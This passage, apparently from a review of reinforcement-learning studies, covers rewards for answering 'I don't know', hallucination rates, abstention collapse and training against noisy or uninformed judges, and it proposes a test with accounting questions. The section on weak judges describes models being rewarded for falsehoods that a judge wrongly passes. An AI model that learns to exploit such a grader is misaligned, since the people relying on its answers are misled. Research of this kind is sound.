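| Qwen 2.5 7B, 0 for "I don't know" | 12.9% | 18.6% |

The first reward made the models almost stop abstaining, so they gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues' argument predicts this result. The second reward cut wrong answers by more than half, but it also lowered the share of correct answers by 1 to 4 percentage points.

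Wei and colleagues also report results for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which normally uses a reward model fitted to people's preferences. Without retrieved documents, this training raised the rate of wrong answers to 57.8% for Llama and 62.5% for Qwen. With documents, it lowered the rate from 54.1% to 49.6% for Llama and from 46.5% to 45.6% for Qwen. The results therefore do not show that preference rewards always increase hallucination.

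Rewarding abstention has produced mixed results in medicine. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested it on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. A reward of 0.3 for "I don't know" reduced Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers from 32.5% to 10.3%, and the model abstained on 41% of the questions. The same reward led a smaller model, Granite-3.3-2B, to abstain on every question. The method failed on open-ended questions because the model initially said "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce it.

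Too much abstention can also stop a model from learning. *KARL* (2026) reports that rewards of 1, 0 and −1 can push a model to abstain too often early in training. If every answer in a group is "I don't know", the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) develops a theory of such collapses and presents it as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal.

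### Random errors and repeated ones

Some evidence suggests that training can tolerate a faulty grader. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports an experiment that added random errors to the rewards for programming tasks. The model's peak score on the real tests was 0.892 when the false positive and false negative rates were both 5%, 0.869 when both were 30%, and 0.781 when both were 50%, which makes a verdict no better than a coin toss. Most of these figures come from single runs.

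A judge that lacks knowledge probably does more harm than these figures suggest. When errors are random, correct programs pass more often than wrong ones, so training will favour correct programs over many attempts. But a judge that has learned something false passes the same false answer every time, and further training reinforces that answer.

Programming tasks also give the model a chance of finding a correct answer. If the model never learned a fact, its group of answers may contain only falsehoods and "I don't know". The result then depends on how often the judge passes the falsehoods. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses faulty rewards with Youden's J, the rate at which a judge passes correct answers minus the rate at which it passes wrong ones. J is 0.29 for the invented judge overall and zero on the questions that judge cannot answer. Because J does not measure how the judge scores "I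 don't know", even a fairly high J does not guarantee that "I don't know" will earn more than a falsehood.

Other evidence is less direct. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found higher hallucination rates on three benchmarks in models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning or on long written reasoning. The paper suggests that rewards based only on the final answer may be responsible, but comparing finished models cannot establish the cause. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that weaker judges may accept overlong wrong answers and mislead training, although its own judge, GPT-4o, had access to the correct answers.

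There is little direct evidence about fields the judge does not know. None of these experiments trained a model on the verdicts of a judge that lacked specialist knowledge and then had experts count the model's false claims. A suitable test would train two copies of a model on the same accounting questions with the same judge, but give the judge verified reference answers only when it grades the first copy. If the second copy made more false claims, mainly on questions the judge could not answer without the references, the judge's lack of knowledge would be the likely cause.
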